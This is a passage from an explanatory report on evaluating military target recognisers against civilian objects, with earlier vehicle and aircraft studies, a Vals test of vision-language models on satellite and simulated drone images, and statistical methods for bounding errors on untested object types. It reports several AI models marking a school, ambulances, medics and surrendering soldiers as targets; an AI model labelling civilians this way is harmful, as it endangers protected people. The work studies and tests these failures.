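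The new method did worst on the second split, although tracks and wheels look quite different to a person. All five known classes had tracks, so the network probably learned little about them because they didn't help tell the classes apart. A vehicle without tracks could then still match a tracked class in its other features. A recogniser whose targets are all tracked may therefore reject wheeled civilian vehicles less reliably than its developers expect.

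Cuellar and colleagues say that their method does not compromise accuracy on known classes. That was true in the first split, where it had the highest accuracy of the four methods, but in the third split another method named 79.6% of known vehicles correctly, almost ten points more than theirs. Multiplying the two scores can change which class ranks highest, so the second network can affect which class the method names as well as whether it rejects the image.

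They also repeated the first split with a larger network, ResNet-18. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.9% to 83.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Vaze and colleagues had found that more accurate networks are generally better at rejecting unfamiliar objects, but in this small case a developer who relied on that finding would have chosen the network that was worse at it.

### Earlier tests on vehicles and aircraft

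Safaei and colleagues believed theirs was the first work on open-set classification for target recognition, but there were at least two earlier studies.

*An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) compared three versions of the support vector machine, a method that separates classes with a flat boundary in the space of features, on infrared images from the Comanche dataset. Scherreik and Rigling sorted the vehicles into three broad classes (wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks) and held out one or more classes from training. The ordinary version cannot reject an object as unknown. The "1-vs-set machine" adds a second boundary parallel to the first and rejects whatever lies beyond it. The third version converts its output into a probability and chooses the rejection threshold from data.

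With three classes, there are only six ways to hold out one or two. Each held-out class is also a whole category of vehicle, defined by its build. Holding out "wheeled" comes closest to the civilian case, since most civilian vehicles have wheels, but the class includes army trucks as well as commercial ones. A system that learned to reject every wheeled vehicle would do well on that test, but the test would not show how it handles tracked tractors and bulldozers.

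In *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models* (2017), Bapst, Tran and colleagues, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories, built recognisers that each accept one type of aircraft. Their main target was the C-130, a military transport with four propellers, and they built a second set for the P-3, a four-propeller patrol aircraft. They trained the recognisers mainly on computer-generated views, making each set of views by applying small random changes to a single drawing of the aircraft seen from above. They tested the recognisers on aerial photographs of airports and military bases from Google Earth.

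| Real photographs | Number | Role when the C-130 is the target |
|---|---|---|
| C-130 | 221 | Target |
| P-3 | 166 | Similar military aircraft |
| Il-38 | 15 | Similar military aircraft |
| Other aircraft of various shapes and sizes | 737 | Confusers |
| No aircraft | 10 | Background |

Bapst and colleagues shifted, turned and rescaled these photographs to make up to 10,000 test images per group. The 4,320 images of Il-38s still come from at most 15 photographs.

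One of their methods adds up evidence that an aircraft is not the target. It describes each picture by numbers that record the direction of edges in different parts of the frame. For each number i, it calculates F_i, the fraction of target training images that lie closer to the average than the new picture does. The score is

S = Σ_i −log(1 − F_i)

A number farther from the average than those of half the training images adds 0.7 to a picture's total, and one farther than those of 99% of them adds 4.6. The recogniser rejects the picture if the total is too high.

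The methods generally rejected the mixed group of other aircraft very well, but their results on similar military aircraft and empty background were less consistent. The scoring method above couldn't separate the P-3 from the Il-38 because it gave them nearly the same scores. One support vector machine trained on computer-generated P-3s accepted C-130s as readily as P-3s. Real targets also scored differently from computer-generated ones, so a developer would need real photographs of the target to set a threshold.

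The mixed group evidently included passenger jets, but the test is weak evidence of how the recognisers handle them. The frame is sized for a C-130 and cuts off the edges of larger aircraft, so a recogniser may reject an airliner because its wings extend beyond the picture. Some of the recognisers had also trained on part of the mixed group as counterexamples. The Electra airliner would be a harder civilian case, because Lockheed developed the P-3 from it and the two look much alike from above.

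### Recognisers without a list of classes

A vision-language model is a general-purpose AI model that takes images and written instructions and outputs text or the coordinates of a point or box in the image. Its developer gives it no fixed list of targets. A user might send it a drone photograph with an instruction to mark the military targets, leaving the model to determine which objects fit that description.

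It is hard to find an object that a model that marks objects in response to an instruction has never seen, as it is with backbones trained on web images. The model rejects an object by leaving it unmarked and gives no score to compare with a threshold, so evaluators can't draw an ROC curve. They can still measure the share of civilian objects that the model marks. The wording of the instruction is part of the system, so a rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

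"Military target" is also a different kind of class from "T-72". The label "T-72" describes what a vehicle is, whereas marking a building as a military target describes its function, which under Article 52 can depend on location, purpose and use as well as nature.

The US military already uses such models in targeting. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that the Department of Defense has adopted them much faster than anyone can test them for real use. The department has used older image-recognition software for targeting since 2021.

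### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security, the school building was originally part of the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the area was military.

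In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a test that used this site. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov gave 14 current models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to identify military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the models answered with points or boxes, that some instructions limited them to three targets, and that Vals counted the school as marked if a point fell within the building's outline or a box covered it.

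Each model had 32 standard trials. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries Bloomberg's story, gives the count for Claude Opus 5.5. Albeu's Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* gives percentages for seven models, and the other counts below are calculated from those percentages.

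| Model | Developer | Trials in which the model marked the school | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 of 32 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0 of 32 each | 0% |

Outdated pictures can't explain these marks, because the photographs showed the wall between the school and the base, and one showed children in a playground.

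Schools are a familiar category to these models, but this one was misleading because it stood next to a base. Methods for rejecting unfamiliar objects would probably not catch it, because nothing about the building itself is new. Evaluators could test the effect of location by editing the same school into an ordinary neighbourhood, or by showing the model a crop without the base. If the error rate fell from 69% to near zero, the base was causing the error.

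The scoring rule also affects the results. A loose box around the whole block would cover the school even if the model had identified only the base as the target. Aiming at that box would still be dangerous, but drawing a box too loosely is a less serious mistake than putting a point on the school's roof. The overall rate can hide this difference. For instance, if half of the trials with Opus 5.5 had asked for boxes, all 16 boxes might have covered the school while only six of the 16 points landed on it.

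A model may have a rate of zero because it recognises the school and leaves it alone, or because it marks very little of anything. Albeu reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, chose a target in only 6% of trials with satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did in 92%. Vals attributes the increase to a January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. If so, the older model's low rate reflects reluctance to mark targets and is weak evidence that it understood the picture better. To interpret the OpenAI models' zeros, a reader would need to know how often they marked the base's own buildings.

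All 32 trials show the same school, so they are a single case and can't give a rate for schools near military bases in general, just as 48 images of the same harvester are a single case.

### Simulated drone scenes

Vals also built a virtual battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine, with almost 200 camera positions from attack, bombing and reconnaissance drones. An image model made the three-dimensional scenes look more realistic, and the researchers added real drone footage from YouTube. They asked the models to search the images for military targets in nearly 400 simulations. Some models marked civilian vehicles, ambulances, medics treating the wounded, journalists in press vests and soldiers who had put down their weapons and raised their hands as targets.

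In the standard trials, Kimi K3.1 Pro chose at least one target 79% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 78%, Claude Opus 5.5 71%, GPT-6.1 Sol 17% and GPT-6 Astra 6%. These rates count scenes with at least one chosen target, not objects labelled hostile. If each scene contained ten civilian objects, a model that marked one object in 79% of scenes would have marked only 7.9% of the objects. The rates would also include correct answers if any scenes contained armed troops or armoured vehicles.

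Medics and surrendering soldiers are a separate difficulty. A soldier with raised hands is the same person in the same uniform as a minute earlier, and his protection depends on what he is doing. Inventories of object types and lists of known classes don't cover him, so an evaluator would have to test the whole scene, as with the column of tractors and the men loading gas cylinders.

### The developers' replies and the study's limits

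An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the examples were "very clearly" against the company's rules and that it bans users who do this. He added that current frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in real military operations. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses that Vals simulated, and Google said its models aren't intended for them. All three described existing safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they were developing more. DeepSeek and SpaceX's xAI did not respond. None of the replies Bloomberg reported disputes that the models marked civilians.

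Vals tested commercially available models, not a weapon system. It left out military doctrine, legal checks and human review, and had no access to the versions made for governments. The trials don't show that any of the tested models contributed to the Minab strike. IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI all played a part in the strike, while Semafor's sources blamed people. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the US military uses to plan strikes, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

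Vals also says that today's language models are too slow to guide an attack drone in real time. Jaff and Ozerov are more concerned about an indirect use, in which a developer uses such a model to label large amounts of drone video and then trains a small, fast recogniser on the labels. If the large model has marked ambulances as targets, the small one learns to classify them as hostile. Evaluators who then tested it on ambulances could discover that it had been trained on them only by checking the training labels.

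## What a finite list of objects shows about an unlimited one

The farming plan tests 60 types of object, and most of the published tests have about ten. An army wants to know how often the recogniser will give a hostile label to the next civilian object it meets, which may not be on any test list. Statisticians have worked on the same problem with surgical complications, undiscovered insects and software faults. Under certain assumptions, their methods can quantify how strong the evidence from an error-free test is.

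### A sum over object types

The hostile-label rate in use depends on how often the system meets each type of object and how often it mislabels that type:

H = Σ_i q_i h_i

Here q_i is the share of the system's encounters with unfamiliar civilian objects that involve type i, and h_i is the share of those encounters in which the system labels the object hostile. The q values add up to 1. If pipe trucks make up 2% of encounters and the system labels them hostile 90% of the time, they add 1.8 percentage points to H. Sheds that make up 30% of encounters and are labeled hostile 1% of the time add 0.3 points.

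A test measures h_i, and only for the types in it. The rest of the sum has to come from elsewhere.

| Object types | How often the system meets them (q) | How often it labels them hostile (h) |
|---|---|---|
| In the test | Counts from the district | Measured, under the test conditions |
| In the inventory but not in the test | Counts from the district | Inferred from the randomly drawn types |
| Missing from the inventory | Only a total, and only as an estimate | Unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1 |

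Registers are a rough guide to q because they count the machines that exist rather than the machines a drone encounters. A harvester is on the register all year, even while it is stored in a shed where a drone wouldn't see it. Vehicle researchers count encounters directly. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates how many times per hour of driving a car encounters each category of situation. It does this by tagging recorded data with labels such as "braking" or "leading vehicle" and searching for combinations of them. Evaluators could do the same with recordings from drone flights over the district.

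### No failures in 60 types

Suppose the evaluators draw 60 types at random from the inventory, and the recogniser gives none of them a hostile label in any image. Some types outside the sample may still fail. If a share p of all types would fail, the chance that all 60 pass is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 4.6% when p is 5% and 30% when p is 2%, so a clean result would be quite surprising at the higher failure rate but not at the lower one.

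The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures on a random sample of 60 types of object, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across all types is 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of types tested, here 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

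| Randomly drawn types, none failing | Upper 95% limit on the share of types that would fail |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The farming plan has 60 types, but only the 40 chosen at random count towards n, because the evaluators picked the other 20 as hard cases. If none of the 40 fails, the result supports an upper limit of 7.2% on the share of types that fail. Failures raise the limit quickly. In the small test described under scoring, the recogniser mislabelled four of 40 types in most of their images. That is 10% of the types, but the upper limit is about 21%.

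A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 types, ten times as many as the farming district has. But the formula assumes an endless supply of types, and the district's inventory is finite. If 60 of the 300 types are tested and all pass, the upper limit is 13 failing types, or 4.3%. If all 300 pass, the only remaining doubt about types concerns any missing from the inventory.

The limit also applies to types of object, not to encounters with them. A random sample of 60 types from 300 has an 80% chance of missing any particular one, including the tractor model that makes up 700 of the district's 2,000 machines. If the system failed on that model, it would fail on only one type in 300 but in about a third of encounters. The evaluators can avoid this by testing all the most common types and sampling only from the rest.

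Averaging the upper limits of separate groups gives a more pessimistic result than pooling their data. If the evaluators split the 60 types into five groups of 12, the limit for each group is 22%, and so is the average. Pooling the same 60 clean results gives a limit of 4.9%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding of pessimism as a weakness of the rule of three.

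Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to any use of such limits in later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior (a distribution for the unknown rate before the test) and updates it with the results. They also warn that priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 60 object types with no failures, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1.6%, while another standard neutral prior gives 0.8%.

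They propose using what the evaluators already know. If a similar recogniser failed on five of 50 types in a neighbouring district, and the evaluators consider that result fully relevant, the combined estimate of the failure rate is 5 out of 110, or 4.5%. That is higher than the estimate from either neutral prior, and probably more realistic for a planner.

### Why more images of each type add little

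Taking another hundred pictures of a harvester is much cheaper than finding another kind of harvester, but how far extra images can make up for a short list of types depends on how similar the results are within a type. Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the within-type correlation ρ. It is 0 if two images of the same type are no more likely to get the same result than two images of different types, and 1 if all images of a type always get the same result.

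With m images per type, the total number of images has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 images of each of 60 types and a within-type correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 6,000 images therefore give about as much information as 119 independent ones.

| Images per type | Total images of 60 types | Equivalent independent images |
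|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 600 | 109 |
| 48 | 2,880 | 118 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 119 |
| No limit | No limit | 120 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of types divided by ρ, here 60/0.5 = 120, and ten images per type already come close to that limit. Ten images of each of 120 types, 1,200 images in total, would give an effective sample size of 218.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible here. In the small test, where four types accounted for most of the errors, the usual estimate of ρ is 0.48. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the types, ρ would be about zero, and each extra image would count almost as much as an independent one. So the correlation is high when the recogniser's errors depend on the type of object, which is the kind of error a test on unfamiliar objects is meant to find.

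Ignoring the correlation can make a clean result look far too good. Zero hostile labels in 6,000 images would give a limit of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, if the images were independent. The limit rises to 2.5% if they are treated as equivalent to 119 independent images, and to 4.9% if the 60 types are counted as the sample. The 2.5% figure requires an estimate of ρ, which a clean test can't provide because all its results are the same. Evaluators who have no failures should therefore count types.

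The extra images narrow the uncertainty about the types in the test. If the recogniser mislabels a harvester only from one angle, 100 images are more likely than ten to include that angle. But the extra images can't show how the recogniser would label a machine that isn't in them.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

The limit of 4.9% applies only to types in the inventory, each of which had a chance of selection, so it doesn't cover a home-made trailer that nobody listed. To estimate how often the system would encounter such objects, evaluators can compile a log of encounters by flying the drone over the district on ordinary routes, identifying every civilian object its camera records and counting how many times each type appears.

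The share of future encounters that will involve types not yet in the log is called the missing mass. Good and Turing's estimate of it is remarkably simple:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once and n is the number of encounters. If 46 types appear once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate is 46/2,000, or 2.3%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the formula as a leave-one-out check. We remove one encounter from the log and look for its type among the other 1,999. The encounter counts as a surprise if its type is missing from them, which happens only when that type appeared once in the log. Repeating this for each of the 2,000 encounters gives 46 surprises.

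Evaluators can now put a number on the last row of the sum. Suppose they have tested every type in the log, and the hostile-label rate over those types, weighted by encounters, is 1%. In the worst case, the recogniser labels every unseen type hostile:

H ≤ 0.977 × 1% + 0.023 × 100% ≈ 3.3%

About 2.3 of the 3.3 percentage points in the worst case come from objects nobody has tested. Halving the error on familiar farm machinery would lower the worst case only to 2.8%, so a longer log would help the evaluators more.

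If the evaluators have tested only some of the logged types, the gap is bigger. Suppose the tested types account for 90% of encounters and untested types in the log account for another 7.7%. With no assumption about untested types, the worst case is 0.9% + 7.7% + 2.3% = 10.9%. The obvious next step is to test the remaining types in the log, because the evaluators know what they are and where to find them.

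A small missing mass can include many types. Chao's lower bound, a related estimate, is that at least f₁²/(2f₂) types remain unseen, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 46 types seen once and 20 seen twice, the bound is about 53. A missing mass of 2.3% also means that the drone will meet a new type about once every 43 encounters, which could be several times a day.

### Species counts in software and vehicle testing

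Software testers already use these estimates. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist and each path through the program's code as a species. If no input has caused a crash, every crashing path is still undiscovered, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is also an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

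In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on an image-handling program and generated 973 million inputs. It found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and Chao's formula gave an estimated total of 5,408 paths. The estimated share of paths discovered was 77.6% after 12 hours, 97.7% after a day and 99.7% after a week. Böhme also checked the estimators on six security-critical programs, using more than eight months of total running time. The estimators' bias was fairly low and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

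The analogy is weaker for the step from "no crash" to "no error". A program given the same input behaves the same way each time, so one run shows whether that input crashes it. A recognition system may classify a combine harvester correctly at midday and wrongly at dusk. A single photograph of a type is therefore hardly a test, even though the Good–Turing formula no longer counts that type as missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum number of examples for each condition a machine-learning system will face, then estimates the share of use that occurs in conditions with fewer examples. For the farming district, that could be the share of encounters with types for which the evaluators have fewer than, say, two separate machines to photograph.

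Researchers face a similar question when testing automated cars. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to own every card in a set. The paper calculates how many recorded situations a dataset needs to include every category above a certain frequency, at a given confidence level. By the same reasoning, evaluators need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing a particular type of object that makes up 0.1% of encounters. For a 95% chance of seeing all of 100 such types, they need about 7,600.

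### How far to trust the 2.3%

The 2.3% estimate has sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the Good–Turing estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 2,000 encounters, the typical error is up to 1.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. This figure assumes the least favourable mix of types, so the error in a real district may be smaller.

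The missing mass also varies from one log to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper about why language models invent facts, cites a bound that holds for any mix of types. The chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of encounters. For 2,000 encounters and a 5% chance, ε is 3.9 percentage points. So even if the average were exactly 2.3%, evaluators who want 95% confidence and assume nothing about the mix would have to allow for a missing mass of 6.2%, and the worst case for H would be about 7.1%. Reducing ε to one point takes about 30,000 encounters.

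Small estimates are the least reliable. If no type in the log appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the district could still contain types missing from the log. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the missing mass for every possible mix of types. That kind of accuracy requires some assumption about how rare the rare types are.

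Sampling error at least shrinks with a longer log. The calculation also depends on four conditions that a longer log doesn't secure:

- the logged encounters are independent draws from the mix that the system will meet;
- everyone agrees on what counts as one type;
- the season and the place stay the same;
- nobody changes how objects look in order to fool the system.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent, but vehicles often come in batches. If a haulage firm sends 40 identical pipe trucks down a road during one flight, the log records 40 encounters with that type. The type doesn't count as seen once, although a single event brought all the trucks, so the estimate comes out too low. The evaluators can instead count the flights on which each type appears. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers samples in which several types appear together, and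 provides a confidence interval for any sample size. If 30 types appear on exactly one of 100 flights, the next flight should turn up about 0.3 new types on average.

A log also can't include anything that its sensor and route don't reach. Böhme makes this point about fuzzers, which can generate only some of the inputs a program might receive, and compares them to an ecologist's net that lets through anything smaller than its mesh. If the drone records only what its detector picks out, the log omits every object the detector missed, including some it might pick out if the drone flew lower.

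The search itself can also change the mix. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's fuzzing runs, the formula predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by 15 minutes. The fuzzer covered 83.3%, because it had found something new and begun to concentrate on similar inputs. Reconnaissance crews change the mix in the same way when they return to an area that interested them.

Böhme's paths are well defined, but types of civilian object depend on how the evaluators sort them, so the missing mass can change even when the recogniser and the district stay the same. Suppose the 46 single appearances come from sorting vehicles by model. If the evaluators also distinguished loads and attachments, perhaps 300 types would appear only once, and the missing mass would be 15%. If they sorted everything into "tractor", "truck", "shed" and a few other groups, no type would appear only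 once, and the missing mass would be zero.

The right definition of an object type depends on what changes the recogniser's answer, which can include a vehicle's load. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) avoids sharp boundaries between types by counting an object as seen if it lies within a chosen distance of one already in the sample. The estimator then counts the logged objects with no neighbour within that distance. Evaluators might measure distance between the features the recogniser computes, because two objects with nearly the same features will get nearly the same scores. The result would still depend on the distance they chose. A fair compromise is to fix the definition before the flights and also publish the estimate under a finer and a coarser one.

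A log from June to September has no sugar-beet harvesters if farmers there lift beet in October. If 10% of October's encounters involve machines missing from the summer log, the worst case rises from 3.3% to about 13%. Nobody could tell this from the log alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the features of a set of test scenes with those of the area of use, and treats the true distribution in that area as unknown. That assumption suits a farming district too, since even the best log describes a past season.

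War changes the mix of objects more than the passage of time does. A peacetime log would contain few scenes like those that preceded the strikes near Djakovica and Jabalya.

Unlike weather and harvests, an opponent can react to the recogniser. Someone who learns that it mistakes pipe trucks for rocket launchers can put pipes on ordinary trucks to draw fire, or park army vehicles among them. In the sum, this means the opponent chooses the q values. If they can choose them freely, H can rise as high as the largest h_i, which was 90% for the four troublesome trucks in the small test. Random sampling doesn't protect against this, however large the sample, because the encounters after the opponent adapts don't come from the distribution the evaluators sampled.

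### What learning theory rules out

A recogniser that learned from targets alone to reject everything else might let evaluators avoid the whole problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies mathematically whether this is possible, using the theory of when learning programs succeed.

Their definition works as follows. A learner receives n examples of known classes and no unfamiliar ones. It then faces a mixture of both. Its risk is

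R = (1 − α) × (error on known objects) + α × (error on unfamiliar objects)

where α is the share of unfamiliar objects in the mixture. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations if some method's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as n grows, at a guaranteed rate, in every situation in the set. A situation is one combination of known objects, unfamiliar objects and α.

If the set includes every conceivable situation, detection is not learnable for any rule worth considering. The reason is easiest to see when some known and unfamiliar objects look the same. Suppose 10% of launcher images and 10% of crane-truck images show only a long shape under a tarpaulin, and let α be the share of all objects that are unfamiliar. Accepting these images misclassifies 0.1 × α of all objects, and rejecting them misclassifies 0.1 × (1 − α). If one object in ten is unfamiliar, accepting is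 better, with 1% errors against 9%. If nine in ten are unfamiliar, the figures are reversed. The training data contain only launchers, so they give no information about α and therefore can't show which choice is better.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even if no unfamiliar object ever looks exactly like a known one. Their theorem covers rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many images, a group that generally includes ordinary neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to rules of any complexity, and to a weaker kind of learning in which the amount of data needed may differ from one situation to another.

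Intuitively, any finite set of launcher images leaves gaps between them. Those gaps could contain more launchers, or they could contain crane trucks. The training images would be the same in either case, so a learner that has only those images can't tell which is true.

Detection does become learnable under some restrictions, the most useful of which is a minimum distance between known and unfamiliar objects. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a procedure that accepts an image as a target only if it could not show an unfamiliar object in any situation the restriction allows. If every civilian object lies farther than a distance τ from every possible target image, the procedure accepts whatever is within τ of a training image. Under this assumption, the recogniser never gives a civilian object a hostile label, and it misses fewer targets as its training set grows. But τ depends on the civilian objects,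 and the target images contain no information about it, so checking the assumption requires examining civilian objects such as crane trucks.

Whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar objects that resemble its targets is unresolved. In an extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues showed that the main impossibility results also hold for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar objects. They wrote that detection may not be learnable when known and unfamiliar objects are similar, and that a theory for such cases is an open question.

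"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" also proves that, when images of trained and untrained objects never overlap, ordinary networks can learn to detect the untrained ones if and only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet that condition. But a 32 × 32 infrared picture with 256 grey levels has about 10^2466 possible versions, and the network must be large enough to separate them in almost any way, so the result gives no reassurance in practice.

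So the theory rules out a training method that is guaranteed to handle every kind of unfamiliar object. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". A developer who claims to have one is either mistaken or relying on an unstated assumption about civilian objects.

The theorems concern the hardest situation in a set, and a real district may be much easier, so they don't rule out a recogniser that works well on the civilian objects of a particular district. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods do better than the theory implies because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems don't restrict testing either. An evaluator who draws 60 types at random can put an upper limit on a finished recogniser's failure rate without knowing how it learned, or whether any method could learn the task in general.

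### Whether a bound is possible

Some people think no test can set an upper limit on the error over all civilian objects, while others think a limit for a stated area and period is enough. Software and vehicle testers have argued over versions of both views for years.

Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that a tester who runs a fuzzer for a year and finds no vulnerability still can't claim with any degree of confidence that none exists. The case for scepticism is even stronger for civilian objects, because the law defines them by exclusion, which leaves the class with no list and no fixed frequencies. The sum over types needs a frequency q for each type, and "all civilian objects everywhere" doesn't supply one, so there is no overall rate for a test to estimate.

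Supporters of a limited claim accept this, but reply that an army uses a weapon in a particular district, for some weeks, with a particular sensor, and not among all civilian objects everywhere. Under those conditions, each kind of object appears with some frequency, which evaluators can estimate by sampling. Böhme gives the equivalent answer for software, that testing can't prove a program has no faults but can put an upper bound on the probability that the next input from the same source will trigger one.

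Road-vehicle engineers have written this idea into ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but meets a situation it can't handle. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous situations meets their acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". This is possible only if they can estimate the risk from situations they haven't identified. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard doesn't give the number or probability of hazardous situations, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk.

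The sceptics' best reply concerns the cost of testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that the events that expose a system's weaknesses may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of very rare events. Finding enough of them to reach high confidence might be unaffordable, even if every known hazard had been fixed. The figures for the farming district support this concern, since a worst case of 3.3% would mean 330 hostile labels in 10,000 encounters with civilian objects, and most of that figure comes from types that nobody has seen.

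Evaluators can partly settle this with more data. Böhme gives a formula from ecology for how the missing mass should fall as a sample grows. With 46 types seen once and an estimated 53 unseen, doubling the log to 4,000 encounters should cut the missing mass from 2.3% to about 1.0%, and the worst case to about 2%. If the longer log instead has 80 types that appear once, the missing mass is still 2.0%, the tail is heavy, and the sceptics are right about how much data a low bound requires in that district. Ecologists advise against extrapolating much beyond twice the sample size, so the evaluators would have to repeat the check instead of projecting the curve down to 0.1%.

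The other objection to the limited claim is that the army may end up using the drone in conditions the claim doesn't cover. A bound for June to September in one district no longer applies when a commander sends the drone to the next valley, or when the fighting changes what is on the roads. This is a harder problem than the size of the log, because the evaluators can't sample future fighting.

A bound for a stated area and period is therefore a legitimate result. It answers the question reviewers ask about particular circumstances in an Article 36 weapons review, whereas no test could produce a figure for all circumstances. But the bound holds only while the log resembles what the drone encounters. An army could check this by continuing to log encounters during use and tracking how often new types appear. If new types appear once in ten encounters instead of once in 43, the 3.3% figure no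 longer applies.

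## Searching for failures and limiting use to tested conditions

In the farming district, about 2.3% of the drone's future encounters would involve types missing from the log, and a random sample of 40 types can easily miss the few that the classifier gets badly wrong. Evaluators can deliberately search for civilian objects that the classifier labels hostile. An army can also restrict the weapon to conditions like those in the test.

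### Looking for objects that fail

Evaluators choose hard cases before anyone runs the classifier, by guessing what it will misclassify. A search starts after the first run and uses the classifier's outputs to choose the next cases. If it gave a concrete pump a score of 0.88, just under a threshold of 0.90, the evaluators would next try pumps with longer booms, other trucks with folding arms, and the same pump from other sides.

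Software can do part of this work. Suppose the drone's flights over the district have produced 50,000 pictures of objects, and the classifier gives 400 of them a hostile label. If no listed vehicle was in the district at the time, all 400 labels are wrong, and people need to identify only the objects in those pictures. They should also check the few hundred pictures that scored just below the threshold. This method finds only objects that the drone has already filmed. To find others, evaluators need people who know the district's machines, such as mechanics, contractors and dealers in second-hand farm equipment.

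### Changing one property at a time

Once a search finds a failure, evaluators try to learn what caused it by photographing the object again with only one property changed. In this invented example, the system has labelled a flatbed truck carrying drainage pipes as a rocket launcher, and the threshold is 0.90.

| Change from the original picture | Score for "rocket launcher" | Result |
|---|---|---|
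| None (pipes, side view, 500 m, warm engine) | 0.96 | Hostile label |
| Pipes removed | 0.35 | Rejected |
| Pipes under a tarpaulin | 0.93 | Hostile label |
| Rear view | 0.89 | Rejected |
| Range of 1,000 m | 0.97 | Hostile label |
| Cold engine | 0.95 | Hostile label |

Removing the pipes cuts the score by 0.61, so the load is the main cause. The rear view also changes the label, but the score falls by only 0.07, and another picture from almost the same angle might pass the threshold. Evaluators should therefore record the score as well as the label, and take several pictures at each setting.

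Changing one property at a time can miss failures that need two properties at once. A crane truck might be rejected with its boom raised at 500 metres and with its boom folded at 1,000 metres, but get a hostile label with its boom raised at 1,000 metres. With two settings for each of four properties, changing one at a time takes five sets of pictures, and trying every combination takes 16. A reasonable compromise is to change each property separately first, then combine those that moved the score most. The evaluators should also retake the original picture at the end. If its score has drifted from 0.96 to 0.85 because the sun has warmed the truck, they can't be sure what caused the other differences.

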